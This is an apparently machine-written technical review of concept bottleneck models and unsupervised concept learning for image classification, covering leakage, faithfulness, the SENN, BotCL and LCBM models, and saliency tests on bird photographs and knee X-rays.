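# Concept bottleneck models with unsupervised concepts: labelling needs and concept faithfulness

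## How concept bottleneck models work and why they need many labels

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, such as "black wing" or "bone spur". It then uses only those concept predictions to predict the label, such as a bird's species or the severity of a disease. A user can look up the concepts behind a prediction and correct any that seem wrong. Someone has to label the training examples for every named concept, which is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to let a network learn some or all of its concepts without labels. Nobody knows in advance what concepts learned this way stand for, and even a labelled concept can depend on the wrong part of the image.

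*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its usual form. Systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes before labels in 2009, but end-to-end networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, soon became more accurate.

### From input to concepts to label

A CBM maps an input x to a list c of k concept values, then maps c to a label y. The function g takes the input and returns k concept scores, ĉ = g(x). It usually consists of a backbone, which is a network already trained on another task that turns raw pixels into features, followed by a layer with one unit per concept. The function f, the task head, takes the scores and returns the predicted label, ŷ = f(g(x)). The bottleneck is that f receives no other information about x. Koh and colleagues build a CBM from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k units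 and adding a loss that ties each unit to one concept. Training requires x, c and y, but prediction at test time requires only x.

Let $L_C$ measure the error on a concept and $L_Y$ the error on the label, with i running over training examples and j over concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the two functions. Independent training fits each of them to the human labels, with no contact between them:

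$$\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both at once, with a weight λ on the concepts:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big( L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big)$$

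A small λ lets the scores drift towards whatever helps predict y. When λ reaches zero, the concept labels no longer affect training and the model becomes a standard network, while a very large λ gives the sequential model. For yes/no concepts, each unit outputs an unbounded number, the logit, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability.

The two-step design allows an intervention, in which a person corrects a predicted concept score and the model recomputes the label. Suppose the head of a knee model computes severity as 2 × (bone spur) + 1 × (joint space narrowing). For one X-ray, g returns 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so the predicted severity is 2.0. A radiologist decides that the spur is an artefact of the scan and sets its score to 0. The model then recomputes the severity as 0.2, without rerunning g or changing the narrowing score.

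Koh and colleagues simulated correcting a model's concept predictions by replacing them with the true values from their test data. On knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a severity grade to about 0.3. When every concept was corrected, independent models improved most, because their heads had been trained on true values. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values, so its scores had evidently come to represent something other than the named concepts.

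### The bird and knee datasets

Two image collections recur throughout this literature. One is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered from Flickr and describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, described each bird by answering 28 questions about features such as belly colour and beak shape. The possible answers make up 312 yes/no attributes. Workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, which later let researchers check which part of a picture a concept score is based on. Caltech warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, on which many backbones are pretrained, so some test photographs may already have been in a backbone's training data.

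The other collection comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people with knee osteoarthritis or at risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale, which they reduced to four levels. The concepts are ten clinical features that radiologists graded, covering bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space.

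The table below shows the 2020 results on the two datasets. The knee column gives root mean square error in grades, and the bird column gives the share of test photographs in which the model misidentified the species.

| Model | Knee error (OAI) | Species error (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |

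The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by six or seven points when the concept predictor was trained without regard to species. Joint training recovered most of that loss. Koh and colleagues took this as good news, since the joint model's average concept error on CUB, the bird dataset, was only 0.031. However, the recovery needs an explanation, because the joint model had the same 112 concepts as the others.

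These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Species accuracy on CUB varies a good deal with the set-up, so comparisons are safer within a single paper than across papers. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.6% for its standard network, while the table implies 82.5% for the standard network from 2020.

### Counting the labels

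Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the 312 bird attributes. Labelling all 112 for each of the 11,788 photographs produces about 1.32 million image-concept labels. One answer about wing colour supplies several of these labels at once, but 28 questions per photograph still require about 330,000 answers. Species labelling requires only one label per photograph, or 11,788 in total.

Each answer also came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and many answers are wrong. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label; otherwise none does. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. Labels assigned to a whole species in this way are called class-level labels, while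 instance-level labels describe each image separately.

Voting shrinks the table to 200 species by 112 concepts, or 22,400 entries, about 1/59 of its original size. This saved no money here because Wah and colleagues had already collected labels for each image. But a team starting from scratch could have an expert fill in the species table from a field guide without looking at any photographs, and each additional concept would require 200 entries instead of 11,788.

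Giving every photograph of a species the same concept labels saves work, but it assumes that all birds of a species look alike in every labelled respect. Koh and colleagues concede that males and females can differ, as can young birds and adults, and that a leg or tail may be out of view. The shared labels also mean that a network can get all 112 concepts right by recognising the species, with no evidence from the wing for "black wing". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, make this shortcut central to their criticism of the benchmark.

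The knee labels are instance-level, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts. The table has 363,690 cells, and filling them in requires a radiologist. Apart from joint space narrowing, the Initiative graded these features only in participants who had reached a certain severity in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, the dataset records the features as absent by assumption.

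In some settings, concept labels can reduce the number of images needed. On knee X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. Judging by the size of the training and validation sets, 63,000 concept labels on roughly 6,300 X-rays took the place of nearly 19,000 further X-rays. This exchange makes sense where each new image requires a procedure on a patient and a doctor will look at the image anyway. On birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage when data were scarce.

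### Why the labelled concepts set the width of the layer

Each unit in the concept layer has its own term in the concept loss, which compares g's j-th output with the j-th column of labels. A 113th unit on CUB would need a 113th column, because without one the unit would have no target and no agreed meaning. The layer therefore has one unit per labelled concept, and the task head receives only these k scores. This means the labelling budget determines the layer's width, which the designer of an ordinary network would choose to suit the task.

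A limited labelling budget can leave the labelled concepts without all the information needed to predict the label, a problem called concept incompleteness. Suppose two species are equally common and share every labelled concept, but differ in an unlabelled one, a pale ring around the eye. Given the true concept values, the head receives the same list of numbers for both species, so it has to treat them alike. If it answers "species A" with probability p, it is right with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the value of p. A larger head or more training photographs cannot improve on this. More generally, the best possible accuracy for birds with concept values c is the share of the most common species among them.

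The example is realistic, since Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. Marcou and colleagues measured the effect by fitting a linear classifier to the true class-level concepts. It identified every species correctly with all 112 concepts, but accuracy fell to 84.9% with 22 because some species then had the same description or were too close together for a linear rule to separate. The perfect score is largely due to the majority vote, which gives each species its own fixed description.

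Marcou and colleagues also tested a "hard" CBM, which rounds its concept scores to 0 or 1 before they reach the head. Cutting the concepts from 112 to 22 lowered its accuracy from 69.6% to 47.9%. That drop of nearly 22 points is larger than the 15 points lost with perfect concepts, probably because a shorter list leaves less redundancy to make up for mistakes in the predicted concepts. The photographs still contained the missing information. On a 22-concept version of CUB, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports 47.6% accuracy for an independent CBM and 73.3% for a hybrid with 500 unlabelled units beside the labelled ones.

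Espinosa Zarlenga gives two reasons why labelling more concepts often fails as a remedy in practice. Annotating every sample with a large set of concepts is costly, and it is hard to tell beforehand which concepts a future task will need. These reasons are the main argument for unsupervised concepts, which are units in the concept layer that train without concept labels. Someone has to work out what these units mean after training.

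### Mutual information and leakage

Researchers often state these ideas in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 50 show crows and 50 show gulls, and 40 of the crows and 10 of the gulls have the label "black wing". The four combinations of species and label have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, while each species and each label value has probability 0.5 on its own. The mutual information between label and species is therefore 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. If every crow had the label and no gull did, it would be 1 bit, enough to decide between two equally likely species. If 25 birds of each species had the label, label and species would be independent and the mutual information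 would be zero.

In this notation, a concept set is complete when I(Y; X | C), the information the input adds about the label once the concepts are known, is close to zero. For the two species that differ only in the eye ring, the concepts give 0 bits about which one is in the photograph, and the photograph itself adds the full 1 bit.

The concept scores can still carry that missing bit. Both species have black wings, so the true value of "black wing" is 1 for each. But g returns a graded score. Suppose it returns 0.90 for photographs of species A and 0.95 for photographs of species B. A person would read both scores as "black wing", but a task head can set a threshold at 0.925 and identify every bird correctly, well above the supposed limit of one half, without any added concept. This is called leakage, where the concept scores contain information about the label beyond what the concepts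 mean. Espinosa Zarlenga formally defines leakage as a score having more mutual information with the label than the true concept does. In this example, the score has 1 bit of mutual information with the label, while the true concept has none.

Leakage can turn a correct intervention into an error. Suppose the model gives a bird of species A a score of 0.90 for "black wing". A user who checks the wing and confirms that it is black will set the score to 1. That is above the cutoff, so the prediction switches to species B.

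The standard account of leakage comes from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which showed that it occurs even in sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives the label. Earlier work had attributed it to joint training, in which the species loss can push extra information into the scores directly. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and a head that used their true values could do no better than 50% accuracy. The sequential CBM reached 69%.

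A score for the concept "four" reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". A seven and a zero are both "not four", but they lie at different distances from the boundary, so their scores preserve some of the layout of the data. Rounding the scores removes much, but not all, of this information. In a related test, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with 100 meaningless ones, each defined by a random plane through the space of pixel values. Unrounded scores for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, and rounded scores did so with 78% accuracy.

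In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes/no concepts, where the task label is positive if at least two are true, and gave the model concept labels for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts predict the task label with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A jointly trained CBM with two units reached 0.999, so the units for the labelled concepts also carried nearly all the information about the missing one. The researchers then added a third, unsupervised unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept and keep that information out of the other two units. It did so unreliably. Across repeated runs, its AUC for the missing concept averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled concepts instead.

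Adding an unsupervised unit is therefore not enough to produce a usable new concept. The method must also constrain what the unit learns. Researchers disagree about how much leakage to tolerate, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign when the concepts are incomplete.

### Two senses of faithfulness

People often call a concept model faithful without saying which of two properties they mean. The first is grounding, which means that a concept score depends on the part of the input a person would inspect for that concept. The second is that the prediction passes through the exposed scores. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish them because a model can have either without the other.

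A strict CBM predicts the label only from its concept scores, but those scores may not be grounded. For example, it may score "curved beak" from the overall look of the species. Another model may have a grounded beak score, one that depends on the beak, but also a direct connection from the image to the label, so its prediction may depend little on that score. Dependence on information outside the exposed scores is called a bypass. Koh and colleagues discussed such a side channel as a way to cope with incomplete concepts, but pointed out that after a user corrects a concept, the direct connection may still carry the model's original estimate of that concept.

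Leakage falls between the two. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.95, the prediction passes entirely through the score, so there is no bypass. But the prediction depends on a difference between scores that has no meaning to the person inspecting them, and a test for bypass alone would miss this problem.

Accuracy does not settle either question, because concept accuracy can be high even when a score depends on something that merely tends to accompany the concept, as long as the two also occur together in the test images. Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on images where this kind of correlation changed. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, so that each species always appeared against one type of background in training and a different type in testing. The CBMs had species errors of 0.48 to 0.50, compared with 0.63 for the standard network. However, their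 concept error was about 0.07, roughly double its level on the ordinary photographs, which suggests that the scores for wings and beaks had depended partly on the background. To test more directly which parts of an image affect a score, researchers use tools such as saliency maps, which show how strongly each region affects a chosen output, or they blur a body part and measure the change in the score.

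Poor grounding also undermines interventions. The head learns from the scores that g produces, so if the "curved beak" score has in practice indicated the species, the head learns to use it that way. When a user looks at the beak and corrects the score, the head still uses the new value as a sign of the species.

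## Self-explaining neural networks: concepts learned by an autoencoder

When concepts have no labels, the training signal can come from the input itself, which an autoencoder learns to reconstruct. Its encoder network turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error, the difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Because the list is much shorter than the image, a good encoder keeps the information that accounts for most of the variation between images.

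In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) treated the numbers in the autoencoder's narrow layer as concepts. Their self-explaining neural network (SENN), which appeared two years before Koh and colleagues' CBMs, trains on inputs and task labels, with no concept labels.

### A linear model whose weights change with the input

SENN starts from linear regression, which people find easy to read because each feature has one weight and the contributions simply add up. It replaces the raw features with learned concept scores c(x), and it lets a second network compute the weights θ(x) afresh for each input:

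$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, c_i(x)$$

Suppose an image of a handwritten digit has concept scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weights for the class "seven" are 2, −1 and 0.4. The score for "seven" is then 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.9, and the explanation is the list of the three concept scores with their weights. Each class has its own weights, and the weights for "seven" may be different for another image of a seven.

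The changing weights make SENN more flexible than a CBM, but they also let the prediction depend on information that is in none of the concept scores, because the network that computes θ(x) receives the whole image. If every score were stuck at 1, the model would just add up the outputs of an ordinary network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the model's capacity into θ. For colour photographs, their concept encoder had two convolutional layers, while their weight network had five much wider ones.

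### What each loss does

The stability loss limits this freedom. If the weights were constant, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the pixels would be θ(x)ᵀJ(x), where J holds the derivatives of the concept scores. The loss measures how far the real gradient departs from that:

$$L_\theta = \big\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J(x) \big\| = \Big\| \sum_i c_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\|$$

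The second form follows from the product rule and contains only the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the weights. A low value means that a small change to the image alters the prediction mainly through the concept scores, so the model behaves like a linear model near each input. The weights can still differ greatly between images that are far apart.

With x̂ for the image that the decoder rebuilds, the full objective is

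$$L_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda L_\theta + \xi L_{\text{rec}}(x, \hat{x})$$

The first term rewards correct labels, and the last rewards scores that preserve the content of the image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also call for only a few concepts to be active for any one input (sparsity), so that the concepts overlap less. Their formula has no separate sparsity term, although their appendix calls ξ the sparsity strength and sets it to 0.00002.

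These choices follow from three requirements for a good concept. Fidelity means that the scores should keep the relevant information in the input, which is the purpose of the decoder. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe an input, which is the reason for the sparsity. Grounding means that a person should understand the concept immediately. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "grounding" here in a different sense from the one used so far.

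No loss enforces the last requirement. Instead, the researchers illustrated each concept with the few images in a sample that scored highest for it. If those images all contain diagonal strokes, the reader concludes that the unit detects them. The researchers also suggested generating artificial images that activate only one unit, or inspecting the unit's filters, but left both for later work.

### The original experiments

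SENN classified between 98.7% and 99.1% of test images correctly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, depending on the weight of the stability loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 78.6%. These accuracies are of historical interest only. On MNIST, one concept seemed to correspond to the diagonal strokes common in sevens, and another to stylised twos. The CIFAR-10 concepts mostly reflected dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. In one case the model mistook a deer for a ship, and its explanation showed the blue background counting against "deer". This explanation helps find the error, but a person would not define a deer by the colour of the background.

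Several of the 2018 results have no bearing on learned concepts, because the experiments on medical and criminal-justice tables used the raw columns as concepts. The digit experiments included a test of learned concepts, which set one concept's weight to zero and compared the drop in the predicted class's probability with the original weight. This checks whether the weight reflects the concept's influence on the prediction, regardless of what the concept means. The stability loss also doesn't constrain the concept encoder, and *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) found that small changes to a digit could shift its concept scores substantially without changing the prediction.

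### Looking for the radiologists' concepts

In a more demanding test, Koh and colleagues examined whether SENN would find the concepts that experts already use. They trained it to predict arthritis severity from knee X-rays, with ten concepts to match the ten clinical features in the data, and replaced its small networks with the same ResNet-18 backbone that their CBMs used. They then fitted linear probes, simple regressions that try to predict each radiologist's rating from a weighted sum of the ten learned scores.

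The probes had an average error of 0.676, compared with 0.527 to 0.543 for bottlenecks trained on concept labels. Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. On that scale, the SENN scores accounted for roughly 54% of the variation in the ratings, and the labelled bottlenecks for 70% to 72%.

Probes on an ordinary network, with no decoder and no stability loss, had an error of 0.680. Adding these components in SENN therefore brought its scores no closer to the clinical features, although its ten scores held about as much information about those features as a far wider layer of the ordinary network. A probe is also a generous test, since it can combine all ten units to recover one concept, while a reader inspects one unit at a time. The SENN figure comes from only two training runs. Koh and colleagues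 could not repeat the test on CUB because the standard SENN code needed too much memory. CBM-AUC, a later model with both labelled and unlabelled concepts, was designed to remove this limitation.

### Why good reconstruction does not give a unit one meaning

Suppose one unit of an autoencoder records how dark a bird's wings are and another records the length of its beak. Two new units could replace them, one holding the sum of the old scores and the other their difference. A bird that scored 0.8 and 0.2 would then score 1.0 and 0.6. The decoder can recover the old values by halving 1.0 + 0.6 and 1.0 − 0.6, so it can rebuild the same picture. But the first new unit has no simple name, because a bird with pale wings and a long beak (0.2 and 0.8) also scores 1.0.

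The rest of SENN's objective does not rule out this mixture either. Let an invertible matrix A mix the concept scores, and let the weights change to compensate:

$$c' = Ac, \qquad \theta' = (A^{-1})^\top \theta, \qquad \theta'^\top c' = \theta^\top A^{-1} A c = \theta^\top c$$

The predictions are identical. The same cancellation occurs in θᵀJ, so the stability loss does not change. The decoder can undo A before it rebuilds the image, so the reconstruction loss can also stay the same. All three terms of the printed objective are therefore equal for the nameable concepts and for infinitely many mixtures of them.

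A sparsity penalty can break the tie, but it doesn't always favour the nameable units. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the absolute scores, and the mixed scores are divided by √2 so that both versions have the same overall size. A bird with only the first feature scores (1, 0) on the separate units and (0.71, 0.71) on the mixed ones, so the separate units have the lower penalty. A bird with both features scores (1, 1) on the separate units and (1.41, 0) on the mixed ones, so the mixed ones do. Features that usually occur together, such as the markings of a single species, therefore tend to end up in one unit.

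Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that when data is generated by independent factors, no unsupervised method can guarantee each factor its own unit without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Locatello (2021) explains the proof in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*. For any such model, there is another that fits the data equally well, but changing any factor of the first changes every factor of the second, so a representation that separates the factors of one must mix those of the other. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a suitable assumption can exploit, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

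Squires and Ravikumar (2026), *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, illustrate the same point with a small example that has no mixing matrix. Two observations, u and v, are equally common. One model explains them with a separate concept for each. Another has a concept a, present three quarters of the time, which produces u two thirds of the time and v otherwise, and a concept b, present the rest of the time, which always produces v. Both models predict u and v half the time. When v appears, however, its concept is certain under the first model but equally likely to be a or b under the second. Squires and Ravikumar also note that sparse autoencoders, which some later concept bottlenecks apply to pretrained features, can find quite different concepts when only the random seed changes.

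### A decoder beside an ordinary classifier

Later systems kept SENN's aim but changed the parts around the decoder. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) removed the large network that computes the weights, which reduced memory and training time to about 60% of SENN's. A backbone's features feed an ordinary classifier and a second branch that produces concept scores. A decoder rebuilds the image from these scores, and a single linear layer uses them to predict the label. A fidelity loss penalises disagreement between this prediction and the classifier's. The designer can add a loss for concept labels where they exist, or a task that needs no labels, such as using the concept scores to predict how far the image has been rotated.

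The main accuracy figures come from the ordinary classifier, whose predictions do not pass through the concepts. On an older CUB collection of 6,033 images, the unsupervised version reached 63.1% with this classifier and 61.5% through the concepts, compared with 58.8% for SENN. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and 100 concepts, the corresponding figures were 65.1%, 59.7% and 58.6%, so most of the apparent gain over SENN disappears when predictions are made through the concepts. The two branches disagreed on almost one in ten ImageNet pictures, and in those cases the explanation leads to a different answer from the one the model gives.

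With concept labels, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the birds rose to 65.3%, just above a CBM's 64.2%, but predictions made through the concepts were only 62.6% accurate. Sarkar and colleagues also measured the distance between learned scores and the true bird attributes, which was 1.29 for their unsupervised model, 1.34 for SENN and 1.17 for the CBM. The small improvement over SENN is hard to interpret because an unlabelled unit has no particular attribute to compare it with.

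The images that activated each concept most strongly were more revealing. On CIFAR-10, each concept mostly matched a single class, such as cats or frogs, so telling a user that a picture is a cat because the "cat" concept is active explains very little. On ImageNet, some concepts spanned related classes, including one shared by tigers, cheetahs and domestic cats. When the researchers removed the decoder on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose slightly, but the top images for each concept no longer had an obvious common property. This suggests that the decoder helps, though the evidence is a visual comparison on one dataset. A model with five concept units missed some classes, while one with fifteen had two units each for horses, trucks and cars.

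### Attention maps and contrastive training

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Bottleneck Concept Learner, or BotCL, which removes the bypass found in SENN and its 2021 successor. BotCL learns a vector for each concept and compares it with the features at every position in the image, producing an attention map of where the concept seems to occur. It then sums each map and squashes the total to a score between 0 and 1. The prediction is ŷ = Wt, where t is the list of scores and W is a table of weights that, unlike SENN's weights, is the same for every image.

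BotCL can use either of two training signals in addition to the class labels' usual role. One is a decoder that rebuilds the image from the scores. Wang and colleagues expected this to suit digits, whose strokes appear in predictable places, but not natural photographs, where a bird may be anywhere in the frame and fifty scores cannot specify the scene. For those they replaced the decoder with a contrastive loss, which compares pairs of images. It rescales each score to run from −1 to 1 and takes

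$$\sigma\big(\hat{t}^{\,\top} \hat{t}'\big), \qquad \hat{t} = 2t - 1$$

as the probability that two images belong to the same class. With four concepts, two images with identical yes/no scores have a product of 4 and a probability of 0.98. If they differ in one concept, the product is 2 and the probability 0.88. Further losses encourage each concept to look alike across images, different concepts to look different, and scores to stay near 0 or 1.

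The contrastive version reached 74.0% accuracy on CUB species with 50 concepts, compared with 69.3% for the decoder version, 64.2% for SENN and 73.1% for an ordinary network. On digits, the decoder version was slightly more accurate, at 98.3% against 98.0%. The contrastive loss needs no concept labels, but it uses the class labels a second time and rewards giving every photograph of a species the same scores, so it encourages the same species shortcut as class-level concept labels.

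Wang and colleagues tested what BotCL's units represent, using artificial images that contained fifteen known shapes, five of which determined the classes. With fifteen concepts, BotCL classified 99.8% of the images correctly, but its purity, a measure of whether each concept covers only one shape, was 0.744. Simple clustering of the backbone's features had a purity of 0.978 but an accuracy of only 74.7%. When BotCL had five concepts for the five relevant shapes, its purity fell to 0.453. A model can therefore classify almost perfectly with units that respond to several shapes at once, as the mixing argument suggests.

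People nevertheless found many of the bird concepts recognisable. For each concept, thirty online workers looked at images with the attended regions marked and chose phrases to describe them, or said they saw nothing consistent. They found something to describe in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two workers chose exactly the same phrases 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the hand-marked regions. The study shows that the maps often pick out a consistent region, but it does not show that altering that region would change a score.

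BotCL's concept scores also leak extra information, such as how much of the image a concept occupies. When Wang and colleagues pushed the scores harder towards 0 and 1, accuracy fell because the intermediate values had carried this information. Researchers must also tune the number of concepts for each dataset, training tends to fail when that number is large, and accuracy falls below that of an ordinary network beyond about 200 classes.

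### A yes/no score with an embedding behind it

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) attributed the weakness of earlier unsupervised models to how little information one number per concept can hold. Its Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) gives each concept a yes/no score and an embedding, which is a list of 128 numbers. To set the score, the model compares the embedding with a learned reference vector for that concept, converts the result to a probability and uses it to draw a 0 or 1. The decoder then rebuilds the image from the embeddings of the concepts scored 1.

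Training maximises an objective with three parts, where q is the encoder's distribution over concepts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid c)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y \mid c)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first part of the training objective rewards reconstruction and the second rewards correct labels. The third penalises the encoder when concepts are active more or less often than a preset rate. De Santis and colleagues apply this penalty to the average over a batch of images, so with a rate of 0.2, a concept can be clearly present in a fifth of the images and clearly absent from the rest, instead of having a 20% probability in every image.

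As in SENN, the label in LCBM is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the weights depend on the input. A network computes each concept's weights from its embedding, so two images with identical yes/no scores can receive different labels. The difference comes from the embeddings, which the user does not see as scores. Part of LCBM's greater accuracy therefore comes from information that bypasses the scores.

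The table gives results on CUB with 112 concepts and a ResNet-18 backbone. To compute the match, De Santis and colleagues paired learned units with labelled attributes after training to maximise overall agreement. The F1 score reflects both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Species accuracy | Match to labelled concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SENN | 44.8% | 0.41 |
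| BotCL with decoder | 20.1% | 0.34 |
| BotCL with contrastive loss | 51.1% | 0.37 |
| LCBM | 60.5% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary network | 68.0% | – |

LCBM did much better than the earlier unsupervised models on both measures. De Santis and colleagues say it loses no more than one or two percentage points of accuracy relative to an ordinary network, but on these bird images it lost more than seven. The gap shrank to 0.6 points with a stronger backbone, a vision transformer. BotCL's figures are also far below the 74.0% and 69.3% that Wang and colleagues reported.

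LCBM's yes/no scores and preset activation rate are a more plausible explanation for its better match on birds than better reconstruction, since SENN and LCBM had the same reconstruction error there, 0.05. The scores and rate are the kind of built-in assumption that Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires. The closest match, 0.88, was on classifying digits as odd or even, where LCBM's ten concepts lined up with the ten digits.

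De Santis and colleagues also asked 72 people to find the odd one out among images of a concept, pick another image that belonged with a set, and name what the images had in common. Participants did better with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's, by up to 25 percentage points in finding the odd one out and up to 64 in completing the set. The questions used the images that activate each concept most strongly, which can make a concept look more consistent than it is. One concept whose top images show trucks was also activated by a photograph of a turtle, although in that case the activation counted against the correct class.

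Interventions are harder to test when no one has defined the concepts, because there are no true values to put in place of the model's scores. De Santis and colleagues instead swapped scores at random. Accuracy fell sharply on five of their seven datasets but changed little on skin lesions and on odd and even digits. To switch a concept on, they also had to replace the image's embedding with the concept's reference vector, which is the same for every image.

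## The 2021 saliency test on bird photographs and knee X-rays

Supervised concepts are easier to check than unlabelled units, because we know in advance which part of the picture they should depend on. A score for "leg colour", for example, should depend on the leg. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps to run this check on the CUB bird photographs, and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They also used knee X-rays to test whether a concept score contains more information than the concept itself.

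### How to compute a saliency map for a concept

Researchers developed most saliency methods to explain why a network chose a class. To explain a concept, a researcher starts the same calculation from the concept score $g_j(x)$ and leaves out the task head. This works because the target can be any differentiable activation in the network, as Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) note in *Grad-CAM*. The simplest map is the gradient, ∂g_j(x)/∂x, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score.

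An important pixel can have a gradient near zero when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because x is at least 1. A concept score has the same problem when a sigmoid has pushed it close to 1.

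Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, usually a black one, to the real image. The value for pixel i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5. IG gives x a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. With many pixels, the values add up to the difference between the scores for the real image and the baseline.

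SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their maps, so small-scale fluctuations in the gradient cancel out. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each feature map records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse picture of perhaps 14 by 14 cells.

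Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP passes the score itself back through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

### One concept at a time on knee X-rays

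For each of the ten clinical features, Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on the OAI X-rays with a single unit in the concept layer. They compared each model with an oracle, a task head that receives the radiologists' true value for that feature. The table gives the root mean square error in severity grades, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Lowest error with one concept | Highest error with one concept | Mean over the ten concepts | Error with all ten together |
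|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
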